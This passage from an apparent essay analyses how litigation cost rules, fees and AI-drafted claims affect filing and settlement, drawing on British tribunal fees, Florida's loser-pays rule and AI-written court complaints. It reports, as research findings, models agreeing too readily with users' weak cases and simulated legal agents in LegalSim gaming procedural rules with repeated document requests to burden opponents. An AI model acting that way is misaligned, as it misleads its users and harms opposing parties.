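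Language models can be very optimistic about arguments they are making. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) asked models to state their chance of winning as a debate progressed. When a model debated a copy of itself, the average rose from 64% at the start to 75% at the end. If both sides of a $100 dispute held those beliefs, the gap between their estimates of one side's chance of winning would be 28 points at the start and 50 points at the end. They could settle under either rule before arguing, but not afterwards. In debates between different models, the average rose from 73% to 83%, which implies a gap too wide for settlement from the start.

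When the experimenters told the models that the odds were even, their average confidence rose only from 50% to 57%. If both sides put their own chances at 57%, their estimates differ by 14 points, which is close enough to permit settlement under both rules. Giving agents a base rate, such as how often similar claims succeed, might therefore do more for settlement than the choice of cost rule. This is a guess from debates with no money at stake, and a model's stated confidence may not determine the offers it makes. Stubbornness could also matter. In a sample dialogue in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025), two GPT-4.1 agents argued over a refund and two hostile reviews, mostly restated their conditions, and had not agreed by the end.

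Optimism also leads agents to file claims that they should expect to lose money on. Suppose a claim is worth $20 and each side spends $20 arguing it. Under loser-pays, an agent with a 50% chance of winning expects to lose $10 by filing. If it believes its chance is 73%, it files anyway, because filing is profitable on average when the chance of winning is above 67%. Under the American rule it would not have filed, since even a certain win would only cover its own costs. Loser-pays therefore makes small claims attractive to claimants who think their cases are strong, including some who are wrong.

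Economists disagree about how much the cost rule affects settlement. Helland and Yoon summarise an objection based on the Coase theorem, the idea that parties who can bargain freely will reach the same efficient outcome whatever the initial rule. If both sides negotiate over costs too, the rule should change the terms of settlement but not its likelihood. Dari-Mattiacci and Saraceno reach a similar result without full information. In their model, each side holds private evidence, and both submit a single offer simultaneously. If the claimant demands less than the respondent offers, they settle halfway between. Each side allows for the other's private evidence and adjusts its offer to the cost rule, so the settlement rate stays the same. This holds for rules that switch at fixed cut-offs, such as the American, loser-pays and two-cut-off margin rules, but not for rules that shift costs gradually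 as the evidence changes.

A platform could run that procedure automatically and almost for free, which would also weaken another obstacle to settlement. *Costly Pretrial Agreements* points out that fully rational parties may end up in court when they must spend money before they can negotiate, because what they have already spent doesn't affect the terms they negotiate.

### Spending, risk and the inability to pay

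So far each side has spent a fixed $20, but loser-pays gives both a reason to spend more. A claimant that expects to win will expect the other side to cover its costs, and each side has more to gain from winning because the loser pays for both.

Suppose a claimant with an 80% chance of winning $100 considers spending another $10 on evidence. Under the American rule it pays the full $10 whether or not it wins, so the evidence must raise its chance by at least 10 percentage points to be worth buying. Under loser-pays it expects to pay only $2 of the $10 and has more to gain from winning, so an improvement of about 1.3 points is enough. The respondent has the same incentive to spend more, and much of the two sides' spending may cancel out. Gong and McAfee, in *Pretrial Negotiation, Litigation, and Procedural Rules*, conclude that lawyers always benefit from loser-pays because it increases spending.

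Heavy spending by one side can also deter the other from seeking review. Helland and Yoon's formula for unequal costs shows that a claimant does better under loser-pays than under the American rule only if its chance of winning exceeds the respondent's share of total costs. If the respondent spends $60 and the claimant $20, that share is 75%. Under loser-pays, the chance of winning needed to make the strong $20 request worthwhile rises from 67% to 80%, and a wealthy respondent might raise it further by promising to spend more.

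Legal systems limit this by restricting what the loser owes. According to Dari-Mattiacci and Saraceno, almost none makes the loser pay all litigation costs. They commonly shift court fees, and some countries add a reasonable, fixed or capped part of the lawyers' fees. A platform could go further and make the loser pay the winner a standard $20, whatever either side spent. In the example, the extra $10 of evidence would then be worth buying only if it raised the claimant's chance of winning by about 7 points, much closer to the 10 points needed under the American rule.

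Loser-pays rules also expose operators to risk. If each side's costs are $20, the strong $20 request ends in either a $20 gain or a $40 loss. An operator with a thousand similar disputes can ignore this variation because it will earn roughly the average. But an operator with a single large dispute may give up a good claim or accept a poor settlement to avoid risking a ruinous loss. Molot (2013) proposes combining loser-pays with a market in which someone else takes on that risk for a price. Small operators could use the same arrangement if insurers could judge their agents' claims cheaply.

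Loser-pays rules can also deter too little, because some claimants can't pay the respondent's costs if they lose. Suppose a claimant has paid its own $20 and has no other money. Its costs are zero if it wins and *c* if it loses, as they would be if only claimants could recover costs, so the request for $100 with a 25% chance of success is worth making again. Dishonest operators could arrange this by filing from an account that they then empty or abandon. Collecting the money in advance, as a bond does, prevents this but shuts out honest operators that don't have the cash.

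### How few reviews can still deter misconduct?

Analyses of filing thresholds take the original wrongdoing as given. In *Against Compromise*, Klement and Neeman (2005) used mechanism design to study which combination of settlement procedure and cost rule minimizes trials while keeping a fixed difference between what guilty and innocent defendants expect to pay. That difference gives people a reason to avoid wrongdoing. In their model, the defendant knows whether it is liable, the plaintiff knows only the probability that the defendant is liable, and a trial reveals the truth.

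One proof shows that any mechanism with the fewest possible trials must use loser-pays. Trials are expensive, but guilty defendants will pretend to be innocent unless a trial is a real danger to them. For a given number of trials, loser-pays creates the largest gap between what guilty and innocent defendants pay, because the guilty pay the damages and everyone's costs while the innocent pay nothing.

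In their own mechanism, the defendant either admits liability and pays in full or denies it. If it denies liability, the plaintiff either drops the case or goes to trial, where the loser pays all the costs.

In an example with 100 disputes, each buyer claims $100 from a seller, and each dispute that goes to review costs $40 in total. Everyone knows that 80 of the sellers are at fault. In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing strategy, 72 guilty sellers admit it and pay. The other 8 guilty sellers and the 20 innocent ones deny it. Buyers pursue 20 of these 28 cases, chosen at random, and drop the rest.

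- A guilty seller that denies has a 5 in 7 chance of facing review, where it would pay $140. Its expected payment is $100, the same as if it had admitted fault.
- A buyer facing a denial knows that only 2 in 7 of these sellers are guilty. Its expected award equals its expected costs, so it is indifferent between pursuing and dropping the case.
- Innocent sellers pay nothing, so guilt makes a difference of the full $100.

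If each side paid its own $20 of costs (the American rule) under the same procedure, about 21 cases would go to review. The difference between guilty and innocent sellers would fall to about $83, because innocent sellers would pay to defend themselves.

In this example, the threat of review led 72 guilty sellers to pay without one, and most of the claims that do reach review fail. A manager who looked only at the rulings might wrongly conclude that buyers were making frivolous requests.

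The number of reviews doesn't depend on the cost of arguing. If total costs fall from $40 to $10, guilty sellers deny fault less often but buyers pursue a larger share of denials, so 20 cases still go to review. However, the buyer's threat to seek review is believable only if their initial belief that the seller is at fault is at least as high as Shavell's loser-pays threshold, which is 67% for a $20 purchase with $40 of total costs. Below that threshold, the threat doesn't deter sellers, so every seller denies fault and every buyer gives up.

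The mechanism also depends on preventing the parties from settling after the seller denies fault. A guilty seller heading for review expects to pay $140 and the buyer expects to receive at most $100, so both would gain from a private deal for, say, $110. If sellers could count on such deals, fewer would admit fault at the start. Klement and Neeman suggest that courts should refuse to enforce late settlements. A platform that holds the money in escrow can block these settlements more easily than a court can, but it can't stop two operators from paying each other outside the platform.

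Klement and Neeman find that minimizing trials still requires loser-pays even if the court makes errors. That doesn't help the strong $20 request, because their model leaves out how loser-pays affects which suits people file and how much they spend. Klement and Neeman (2008), in *Civil Justice Reform*, add that results of this kind may depend on who knows what, whether the parties can renegotiate, and how rational people are. The first is a serious concern with agents. The seller's agent in the escrow case reported a ZIP code that its own records contradicted, but it may not have known that it was wrong, and a guilty party that believes itself innocent will not plead guilty to save costs.

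### Disputes without lawyers

The filing thresholds are arithmetic and apply to any claimant that responds to money, as does the harm from reviewer error. But the amounts that gave loser-pays rules a strong effect in the examples come largely from the price of legal work.

*Accord* (2026), a design for automated arbitration in which jurors vote on disputes, gives the example of a freelance developer and a client who disagree over 2,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Filing the dispute costs 15 USDC plus transaction fees. If the other side also spent 15, then before transaction fees, filing would be worthwhile with a chance of winning above 0.75% under the American rule or about 1.5% under loser-pays, so almost any claim would be worth making under either rule. In the model of courts in *AI and the law* (2024), generative AI also increases the incentive to litigate under loser-pays,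 as it does under the American rule.

A platform can restore the effect by making the loser pay for the review as well. If arguing cost nothing and the loser paid a $40 review fee, claimants would face the same loser-pays thresholds as in the four-request example, 29% for a $100 dispute and 67% for a $20 one. Neither side could raise the fee by spending more, and it would pay for the reviewer's time, which a rule that only moves money between the two sides does not. But a fixed $40 fee would still deter the claimant with the strong $20 request if the reviewer wrongly rejected a third of valid claims. A smaller fee for small disputes would help. At $10, the threshold for a $20 request is 33%, and a claimant with a 60% chance of winning would expect to gain $8.

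## What happened when courts and tribunals changed their fees?

In theory, a flat fee deters small claims more reliably than weak ones, while a loser-pays rule deters weak claims and makes small, strong ones affordable. Two legal changes come close to testing this. Britain charged workers to bring employment claims from 2013 to 2017, and Florida made the losing side in medical malpractice suits pay the winner's legal fees from 1980 to 1985.

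### Fees in British employment tribunals

Employment tribunals decide disputes over unpaid wages, unfair dismissal, discrimination and other rights at work. Workers can bring most of these claims nowhere else. The tribunals charged nothing until July 2013. After that, a worker with a simple claim, such as one for unpaid wages, paid £160 to file and £230 for a hearing, or £390 in total. A claim for unfair dismissal or discrimination cost £250 to file and £950 for a hearing, or £1,200 in total.

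The trade union UNISON challenged the fees in court, and the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017) describes how the government set them. The government mainly wanted tribunal users to pay more of the tribunals' cost. It also hoped to encourage early settlement and discourage weak or vexatious claims. Officials assumed that each £100 of fees would reduce claims by between 1% and 5%, so the £390 fee would remove at most about 20% of claims and the £1,200 fee at most about 60%.

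In the long run, claims fell by 66–70%. Simpler claims fell further than complex ones, although the fee for simpler claims was only a third as large. The fee's size relative to the award seems to have mattered more than the amount in pounds, which is what the officials had considered.

Other sources give figures of up to nearly 80%, partly because they count different things. Adams and Prassl, in *Vexatious Claims*, found an immediate drop of 73% in claims, 70% in complaints and 65% in cases. One claim can include several complaints, such as unfair dismissal and sex discrimination, and workers who sue together over the same events count as one case. Their figure of nearly 80% is for claims within the first year. Ford (2018), in *Employment Tribunal Fees and the Rule of Law*, averaged almost four years of data and found a fall of 67% in cases with one claimant and 72% in group cases.

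The fees caused most of this fall. The government's own review estimated that the improving economy would have reduced single claims by only about 8%. Claims rose again after the Supreme Court struck down the fees in July 2017. Ford, who had argued against the fees in court for the Equality and Human Rights Commission, reports that single claims in August and September were double the monthly average of the previous year. Single claims had fallen to about a third of their earlier level under the fees, so doubling brought them back to roughly two-thirds.

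### A refund that the winner had to collect

The flat fee had a loser-pays element, because a tribunal could order a losing employer to reimburse the claimant's fee, and appeal rulings held that it normally should. But the claimant had to get the money from the employer, and many employers didn't pay. A government study from before the fees found that even after enforcement action, only 49% of successful claimants received their full award. Another 16% received part of it, and 35% received nothing.

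Suppose a worker is owed £600, the median award for unpaid wages according to Adams and Prassl. If a winner always receives the £600 and the £390 fee, filing is worthwhile when the chance of winning is above 39%. If a winner has only a 50% chance of receiving both sums, and otherwise gets nothing, the threshold doubles to 79%. With the same risk of non-payment, the threshold for a dismissal claim at the median award of £5,016 is only 39%. At that risk, filing is therefore not worthwhile for a worker with a 75% chance of winning an unpaid wages claim, but it is for one with a 45% chance of winning a dismissal claim.

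Adams and Prassl made a fuller version of this calculation. They put the expected value of a claim at

*p*(*B* − *C*<sub>w</sub>) − (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>l</sub>,

where *p* is the chance of winning, *B* is the award, and *C*<sub>w</sub> and *C*<sub>l</sub> are the claimant's costs after winning and after losing. They took the awards from a 2013 government survey of tribunal claimants. They valued the claimant's time at the minimum wage, allowed for employers who don't pay, and assumed that tribunals always ordered reimbursement of the fee. They then asked how many of the claims that had succeeded would have been worth filing under the new fees.

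| Assumed chance of winning | Successful wage claims with a negative expected value | Successful dismissal claims with a negative expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 46% | More than 20% |
| Average for that type of claim | More than 51% | 35% |

These are shares of claims that, before the outcome was known, could be expected to lose money on average. They aren't the share of winners who ended up poorer, since a worker who won and collected everything could still come out ahead. Adams and Prassl go too far when they conclude that 35–50% of claimants should have abandoned even a claim that was guaranteed to succeed, because the most optimistic claimant in their analysis had only a 90% chance of success.

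They also tried a stricter test from the legal aid rules, under which the likely award must be two or four times the likely cost, depending on the strength of the case. This predicted a 59% fall in wage claims and a 43% fall in dismissal claims, which they consider close to what happened. But they used the two-to-one ratio for wage claims and the four-to-one ratio for dismissal claims, and because they could choose a ratio for each type of claim, the good fit is weak evidence that workers reasoned this way.

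The awards support the main point more directly. Before the fees, 34% of successful race discrimination claims led to awards below £3,000. Three years later, only 8% did, and the median award had risen from £4,831 to £13,760. The median rose because the small claims had mostly disappeared, but someone who saw only that figure might think discrimination had become more serious.

Two features of the design made this worse. The tribunal fees did not vary with the amount claimed, whereas fees for small claims in the ordinary County Court start at £50 and rise with the amount. Winners also got their fee back only if the loser paid it. A platform that holds a requester's deposit can return it as soon as the reviewer rules, so the requester doesn't have to chase anyone. If the platform keeps the fee and tells the losing agent's operator to reimburse it, a small request with a strong case will be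 as risky as the British wage claims were.

### Waivers did not repair it

The government expected fee waivers, which it called remission, to protect people who couldn't pay. It predicted that at least 24% of claimants would pay nothing and that another 53% would get a reduction on fees of up to £950. Very few claimants got any help at first, and by 2016 the share was only about 29% of a much smaller number of claimants.

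A worker whose household had £3,000 in savings had to pay in full, however low its income. A redundancy payment could put someone who had just lost their job over this limit. The government could also waive the fee in exceptional circumstances, but it did so only 31 times in a year in which workers filed 86,130 claims.

Acas, the public conciliation service for workplace disputes, surveyed people who had neither settled their dispute nor filed a claim. They most often cited the fee as their reason for not filing, and more than two-thirds of those who cited it said they couldn't afford it. Others said the fee was as large as the money they were owed. An income-based waiver doesn't help this second group unless they are also poor.

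The UK Supreme Court held that fees can block access to justice when people can't reasonably afford them, and also when they make a claim futile. The judges reasoned that no sensible person will pay £390 to pursue £500 unless they are almost certain of winning and of getting paid.

The court also criticised the government for assuming that tribunal cases benefit only the people directly involved. The judges said that rulings settle points of law for everyone, and that employers have more reason to respect workers' rights if workers can enforce them. Setting a fee equal to the cost of review also leaves out these benefits to others.

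The fees didn't raise much money either. The government had expected them to cover about a third of the tribunals' costs, but they covered 13% after waivers. As Adams and Prassl point out, cases fell by 65% in the first year and spending by only 18%, because much of the cost of running a tribunal doesn't depend on how many cases it hears. If a platform employs a fixed team of reviewers, its spending could also fall by much less than its caseload.

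### What happened to the weak claims

The Supreme Court found that the share of successful claims was consistently lower after the fees began, and the share of unsuccessful claims was higher. If the fees had mainly removed weak claims, the remaining ones should have succeeded more often. The government accepted that there was no basis for concluding that only stronger cases were going ahead.

Adams and Prassl add that the share of claims that tribunals struck out or dismissed rose from 15% to 25% in about a year. Some employment judges said claims without merit had become more common because determined but misguided people paid the fee anyway.

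Despite these figures, the fees may have deterred some weak claims. Tribunals had to dismiss a claim if the claimant didn't pay the hearing fee or apply for a waiver, so some of the extra dismissals may have had nothing to do with merit. Some employers who would once have settled also waited to see whether the worker would pay for a hearing. One judge, who also worked at a law firm, said the firm was telling employers that ignoring demands for unpaid wages now carried much less risk. The share of claims that settled through Acas fell from 33% to 8% in 2014/15, then recovered to 31% the next year. Adams and Prassl say the mix of claims changed too much for a firm conclusion about cause and effect.

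It is also unclear how many weak claims there were to deter. Before the fees, tribunals ordered claimants to pay the employer's costs in fewer than 4% of the claims that failed at a hearing. Adams and Prassl treat this as a sign that vexatious claims were rare. But tribunals made such orders only against people who had behaved unreasonably, so the figure leaves out hopeless claims brought by people who had not.

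Tribunals could already target weak claims more precisely by ordering a deposit from a claimant whose case seemed to have little chance of success. Someone has to look at the case before making such an order, which takes time, but a worker with a strong wage claim pays nothing.

### Florida's loser-pays rule

Florida introduced loser-pays for medical malpractice cases in 1980, after doctors and insurers lobbied for it in the hope that it would lower insurance premiums. By 1985 the doctors and insurers wanted it repealed. Gryphon (2011), who favours loser-pays rules, explains that winning doctors often couldn't collect their legal fees from patients who had no money. The law exempted insolvent patients from paying. A court had also ordered one losing doctor to pay the patient's lawyers millions of dollars.

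Snyder and Hughes used insurance records to compare claims from the loser-pays period with claims from before and after it. They used the date of each injury to decide which rule applied. Their main results, as reported by Gryphon and by Helland and Yoon, were as follows.

| Outcome | American rule | Loser-pays rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the patient dropped | 44% | 54% |
| Claims that went to trial | 11% | 6% |
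| Trials that the patient won | 11% | 22% |
| Average award to patients who won (1980 dollars) | $216,000 | $321,000 |
| Average settlement | $74,000 | $94,000 |
| Settlements below $10,000 | 49% | Less than 37% |

Gryphon also reports that the average trial award nearly tripled, from $25,190 to $69,390. This average seems to include patients who lost and received nothing, since 22% of $321,000 is about $70,000. Most of the increase therefore came from patients winning about twice as often, while awards to those who won rose by about half.

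Hughes and Snyder argue that success rates, awards and settlements could all have risen only if the claims that remained when the two sides chose between settlement and trial were stronger than before. The larger share of dropped claims fits this explanation, because a patient with a weak case could avoid paying the other side's costs by dropping the claim early. The fall in very small settlements also fits, since some of those payments had probably settled nuisance claims.

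Trials under the two rules may involve different kinds of case. If a cost rule changes which disputes settle, the average award at trial can rise even though no claim has become stronger. Hughes and Snyder corrected for this with a standard statistical model. Helland and Yoon object that such a correction depends heavily on the mathematical form the researcher assumes, unless there is some outside influence that affects settlement but not the quality of claims.

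### How much could selection explain?

Helland and Yoon instead calculated the largest effect that selection could have had. They used about 6,000 court filings in which the injury and the filing fell under the same rule, and left out injuries from the year before each change in the law. Of the claims that patients didn't drop, 26% were resolved in court under loser-pays and 21% under the American rule.

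They then assumed that loser-pays could move a case from settlement to trial, but never the other way. This follows from the theory that the rule magnifies optimism. It means that about a fifth of the trials under loser-pays were extra ones, which would have settled under the American rule. Nobody can tell which trials these were, but it is possible to work out the two extremes:

- If the extra trials produced the highest awards, removing the top fifth of awards leaves the lowest possible figure for the other cases.
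- If they produced the lowest awards, removing the bottom fifth leaves the highest possible figure.

Under loser-pays, the median award in those other cases was between $335,000 and $685,000 in 2011 dollars, compared with $225,000 under the American rule, so it rose even at the low end of the range. The average award, which a few very large verdicts can shift, was between $421,000 and $1,166,000 under loser-pays and $570,000 under the American rule, so it may have risen or fallen.

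Settlements also seemed to rise. The average was $321,000 under loser-pays, compared with at most $268,000 for comparable cases under the American rule. The published version of the study, *Estimating the Effects of the English Rule*, reports an increase in both the mean and the median settlement. But in the working paper, the settlement result becomes inconclusive once the rule is allowed to affect which claims patients drop, although the result for the median trial award still holds.

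That matters because the two teams disagree about dropped claims. In Helland and Yoon's data, patients dropped slightly fewer claims under loser-pays (33%) than under the American rule (36%), and the two sides settled a smaller share of the rest (74% compared with 79%). Snyder and Hughes had found the opposite on both points. Helland and Yoon tried to match the earlier sample more closely, but their findings did not change. They suggest that the difference in settlement results may come from how each team defined a trial, or from the older cases Snyder and Hughes included.

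Snyder and Hughes, like Helland and Yoon, find that patients won more of their trials under loser-pays. In Helland and Yoon's data, the share rose from 17% to 25%. But Helland and Yoon's bounds rest on an assumption that is false if Snyder and Hughes are right that loser-pays increased settlement. If Helland and Yoon are right, patients did not improve the pool of claims by dropping more weak ones after filing. The improvement would have to come from something else, such as patients never filing weak claims, or preparing better because they had more to gain from winning.

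Helland and Yoon also found a spike in filings in August and September 1985, just before the repeal took effect, and they think these patients were trying to keep the loser-pays rule. A smaller spike came in 1980, just before the rule began. Both spikes would make sense if patients with strong cases wanted the rule and patients with weak cases wanted to avoid it, although people may also hurry to file before any change in the law.

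The evidence from Alaska, which has long had a milder version of loser-pays, is more mixed. A defendant who wins at trial there recovers 30% of its actual legal fees. According to Gryphon, a state study based on interviews with lawyers concluded that the rule led middle-income people to bring fewer weak cases, but not poor people. Small claims over unpaid debts became more common because creditors could expect to recover some of their fees. Most of the lawyers thought the rule did little to stop truly frivolous suits, whose plaintiffs often sued for emotional reasons. These are opinions, not counts of cases, but they fit the idea that loser-pays works best on people who are thinking about money and have some to lose.

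### Why Britain and Florida differed

The rules gave defendants different incentives. A Florida doctor who expected to lose had a good reason to settle a strong claim, because losing meant paying the patient's legal fees as well as the damages. A British employer who expected to lose faced at most the award and a fee of £390 or £1,200, and had a reason to wait because the worker might never pay for the hearing.

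The costs also differed greatly relative to the award. The British fee was 65% of the median award for unpaid wages. In Florida under loser-pays, the defence's median cost in a tried case was about $48,000 in 2011 dollars, or 9% of the median award. Even a patient who had to pay both sides' costs after losing was usually risking much less than the possible award. The Florida results are therefore little evidence of whether loser-pays helps small, strong claims, one of its main theoretical attractions. Alaska's debt claims are better evidence for that, but still weak.

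Lawyers may explain much of the rest. American injury lawyers often work for a share of the award, so they lose money if they accept a bad case. Gryphon cites a survey of such lawyers in Wisconsin. Of the cases they turned down, they rejected 47% only because the other side was probably not liable, 19% only because the damages were too small, and 13% for both reasons. Lawyers like these were already screening claims by merit, and a cost rule gave them a reason to be stricter.

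British workers usually had to judge their own chances. Legal aid generally didn't cover employment disputes, and most claims had to be filed within three months. In 2013 the government also abolished a procedure that let workers require an employer to explain unequal treatment before filing a claim. A charge can't separate strong cases from weak ones if the people paying it don't know which kind they have.

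An agent with one $428 dispute is closer to the British worker, because its operator has little at stake and may not know how reviewers treat similar claims. An operator with records of a thousand past disputes is closer to the Florida lawyer, and could respond to a loser-pays rule by filing fewer weak claims. Telling agents how often similar claims succeed might help them settle, and would also help small operators decide which claims to file.

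### What success rates reveal about missing claims

Suppose a fee changes who files but has no effect on how any claim turns out. The success rate of the deterred claims can then be calculated from the rates before and after:

deterred rate = (rate before − share remaining × rate after) ÷ share removed.

For example, suppose 60% of claims succeed before a fee is introduced. The fee deters two-thirds of all claims, and 54% of the rest succeed. The formula then implies that 63% of the deterred claims would have succeeded, so they were stronger on average than the claims that remained. If this simple model were right for Britain, the falling success rate would mean that the fees had deterred the stronger claims.

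Now suppose the success rate rises from 60% to 70%. Of the claims the fee deterred, 55% would still have succeeded, even though the fee appears to be working.

The same calculation can hide differences between types of claim. Imagine 100 small claims, of which 80% would succeed, and 100 large ones, of which 40% would. A fee that removes 80 small claims and 20 large ones reduces the overall success rate from 60% to 48%. The overall rate could fall even if the fee removed the weakest claims of each type first, slightly raising the success rate within each type. A platform should therefore compare success rates among requests of similar size.

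When a tribunal charges a fee, who still brings a claim can matter as much as what they are claiming. Eisenberg and Farber, in *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, examined more than 200,000 civil suits in American federal courts. Suits brought by individuals were more likely to reach trial and less likely to succeed than those brought by corporations. They explain this by arguing that individuals differ more in how burdensome they find litigation, and those who find it easy will sue with weaker cases. Determined claimants who pay any fee would similarly lower the success rate in a tribunal.

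The formula is only a rough guide because, in real disputes, a charge also affects how claims turn out. British employers became slower to settle, which changed the mix of claims that reached a ruling. In Florida, the success rate covered only the small share of claims that went to trial, after patients had dropped some and settled others. A higher rate is consistent with better claims, but it doesn't measure how many injured patients with good cases never made a claim.

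Acas learned something about the missing British claims by asking people why they hadn't filed. A platform could go further with agents by requiring each one to record the requests it considered but abandoned because of the charge, and having reviewers rule on a random sample for free. That would still miss requests an agent never considered.

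## What happens when AI makes claims almost free to write?

The time it takes to write a claim deters people much as a flat fee does, except that nobody receives a payment. If a worker needs ten hours to write a $500 claim and values an hour at $20, the claim is worth making only if its chance of success is at least 40%, even when filing is free. If a language model cuts the work to half an hour, the threshold falls to 2%. AI agents can write a claim in seconds, so their threshold is about that low from the start.

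A tribunal could restore the old threshold by charging $190, and it could spend the money on judges. But the effort of writing a claim, like a flat fee, poorly separated weak claims from small ones, so making claims easier to write should bring in both weak claims and good ones that were once too small to bother with. Recent filings in American and British courts give some idea of the mix.

### Americans who sue without a lawyer

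Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied about 2.8 million civil cases filed in US federal courts in fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without a lawyer filed 11.33% of the cases before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and 16.94% afterward. Their share was 22.30% in the last quarter of the period.

The number of these cases rose by 55%, from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423. Cases from plaintiffs with lawyers fell by 3%, so the total grew by only about 3%.

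Before ChatGPT's release, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer was rising by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Afterwards it rose by about 3 points a year. There was no clear jump at the release, which fits a tool that people take up gradually. If AI is the cause, it has affected some kinds of claim far more than others. The share grew most in civil rights cases and in the broad "other statutory" category, barely changed in intellectual property cases, and fell in immigration and social security cases.

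Nobody recorded which plaintiffs had used AI, so Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of it in the text of 12,842 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. All came from plaintiffs without lawyers in the two categories that had grown most. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features that are more common in machine-written prose: sentences of similar length, words that language models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Complaints were flagged if their average rank on the three was above the 75th percentile.

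Some complaints from before ChatGPT also pass this test, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted their share. That left 13.9% of complaints that plaintiffs wrote from scratch and 4.3% of those on court forms, which have less room for AI-written text.

The three features appeared in the same documents more often after ChatGPT, which supports using them to detect AI writing. They coincided 1.3 times as often as chance would predict before its release and 2.6 times as often afterward. The flagged share also rose in step with ChatGPT's user numbers, but this is weaker evidence because any two series that climb steadily for three years will do that. The measure misses people who used AI only for research or light editing, so the true share of AI users is probably higher.

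| Complaints written from scratch after ChatGPT's release | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Median legal citations per 1,000 words | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Court waived advance payment of the filing fee | 27.3% | 24.4% |
| Ended before the defendant answered* | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Dismissed* | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, where the court gave a clear judgment* | 6.4% | 8.4% |

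*Finished cases only.

The flagged complaints looked more professional but did worse in court. The difference in win rates means little because it compares only 3 wins in 47 judgments with 28 in 333, but the gap in dismissals is harder to attribute to chance. Cohen-Sasson suggests several explanations. Language models produce citations easily, but judges look for specific facts that make a claim plausible. A model may also agree too readily with a user's view of a dispute, making a weak case feel strong. The effort of writing a complaint may also once have kept some of the weakest cases from being filed.

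The study can't show which of these explanations is right, or whether AI caused the surge or the dismissals. The surge remains after adjustments for court district, type of case and the pandemic, but something else may have changed at about the same time. People who let a model write their complaint may have had weaker cases to begin with. Flagged cases also tend to be newer, because the flagged share rose throughout the period, and a new case that has already finished probably ended quickly. Part of the 7.5-point gap in dismissals could therefore disappear as the slower cases finish.

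Even taken at face value, the gap is modest. Among finished cases, 39% of the flagged ones escaped dismissal, compared with 46% of the others. If effort had been a good test of merit, complaints that took little effort should have done much worse, although some unflagged plaintiffs also used AI, which blurs the comparison. Cohen-Sasson adds that if the win rate stays the same, more filings mean more people winning.

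The filing fee doesn't seem to be what kept most of the newcomers out before. As filings by self-represented plaintiffs grew, the share of these plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Combined with the growth in filings, that implies filings with a waiver rose by about 30% and filings without one by about 70%. For many of the plaintiffs without a waiver, the writing may have been a bigger obstacle than the fee.

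### Britain's free tribunals

British employment tribunals have not charged fees since the Supreme Court struck them down in 2017. They also rarely order the loser to pay the winner's legal costs, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. A worker without a lawyer therefore risked little more than their time by bringing a claim.

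In the year to March 2026, the tribunals received 50,000 claims from individual workers, 39% more than the year before, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). They closed 26,000, 12% fewer than the year before, and the backlog grew by 55% to 64,000. From April to June 2026, the ministry counted 28% more new claims and 6% fewer closures than in the same months of 2025.

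The steepest rise was in applications for interim relief, an emergency order that can keep a dismissed worker on full pay until the main hearing. Employment Tribunals' *Applications for interim relief* (2026), guidance from the tribunals' two presidents, says there used to be perhaps 20 a year across Great Britain. Most offices now receive about 20 a month, often with signs of AI use. Most applications fail, because the claimant must show a much better than even chance of winning the main case. Tribunals must still give each one priority, which delays other people's hearings.

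A law firm's count suggests a smaller increase. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Interim relief* found that published decisions on these applications had roughly tripled since 2023. The count excludes cases that settled before a decision, which may explain part of the difference.

Long waits for a hearing also give people a reason to apply. In October 2025, the south London tribunal was scheduling its longest hearings for early 2029, according to Employment Tribunals' *Minutes of the National User Group meeting* (2025). Pay until the hearing could therefore be worth several years' wages. AI made applying easier while the backlog increased the possible payout, and both make it worthwhile to file with a lower chance of success. The delays also attract requests to jump the queue, which add to the delays.

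Judges blame AI more confidently for complex claims and inflated demands than for the rise in the number of claims. Irish Legal News' *Britain* quotes minutes from March 2026 that record judges' "shared view" that AI was likely behind more complex claims, more applications for interim relief and inflated demands for compensation. According to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026), Judge Barry Clarke, the president for England and Wales, described the link between AI and complexity as anecdotal and saw no obvious explanation for the rise in claims. The headline in Scottish Legal News goes further than he did. In *Employment Tribunals Service*, Levitt (2026) told Parliament on behalf of the government that it had made no formal assessment of AI's effect on the caseload.

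There are other likely causes. Discrimination and whistleblowing claims, which take longer to hear, rose from about 30% of new claims 10 to 15 years ago to 60% by late 2025. didlaw's *The latest news from the National Employment Tribunal User Group* (2026) reports that the tribunals also tried to recruit 36 judges but found the equivalent of 25.5. Most workers must contact the conciliation service Acas before filing, and its *Statistical bulletin* shows that individual cases grew by 40% between July 2023 and September 2025. Contacting Acas takes little writing, so this growth suggests that more workers were in dispute with their employers, or at least more willing to act, and not only that claims had become easier to write.

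The presidents responded to the interim relief applications by limiting hearing time and documents rather than charging fees. Hearings last no more than three hours by default, including an hour for the judge to read. If the parties send more than the judge can read in that hour, they must pick out their most important documents. Tribunals may also limit the number of pages and words. These measures cap the work each application creates but not the number of applications. An office that receives 20 a month could still spend 60 hours on them.

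### Lawful ways to burden an opponent

Most of the people in these courts were using a new tool to write up a grievance. An agent that runs a whole dispute could also choose moves because they burden the other side. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) explores this with a simulated lawsuit in which two agents choose from 13 moves, such as requesting documents, filing a motion, offering to settle or asking the judge to punish the other side. Coded rules determine what each move costs and when it is available, and a simulated judge grants motions and imposes sanctions with set probabilities.

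Agents developed a tactic of sending repeated document requests, broken up by settlement offers. Each request was small enough to avoid a sanction, but the opponent had to spend money answering it, which made settling more attractive. The rules also let an agent file for bankruptcy, which blocked motions and document requests for 60 turns.

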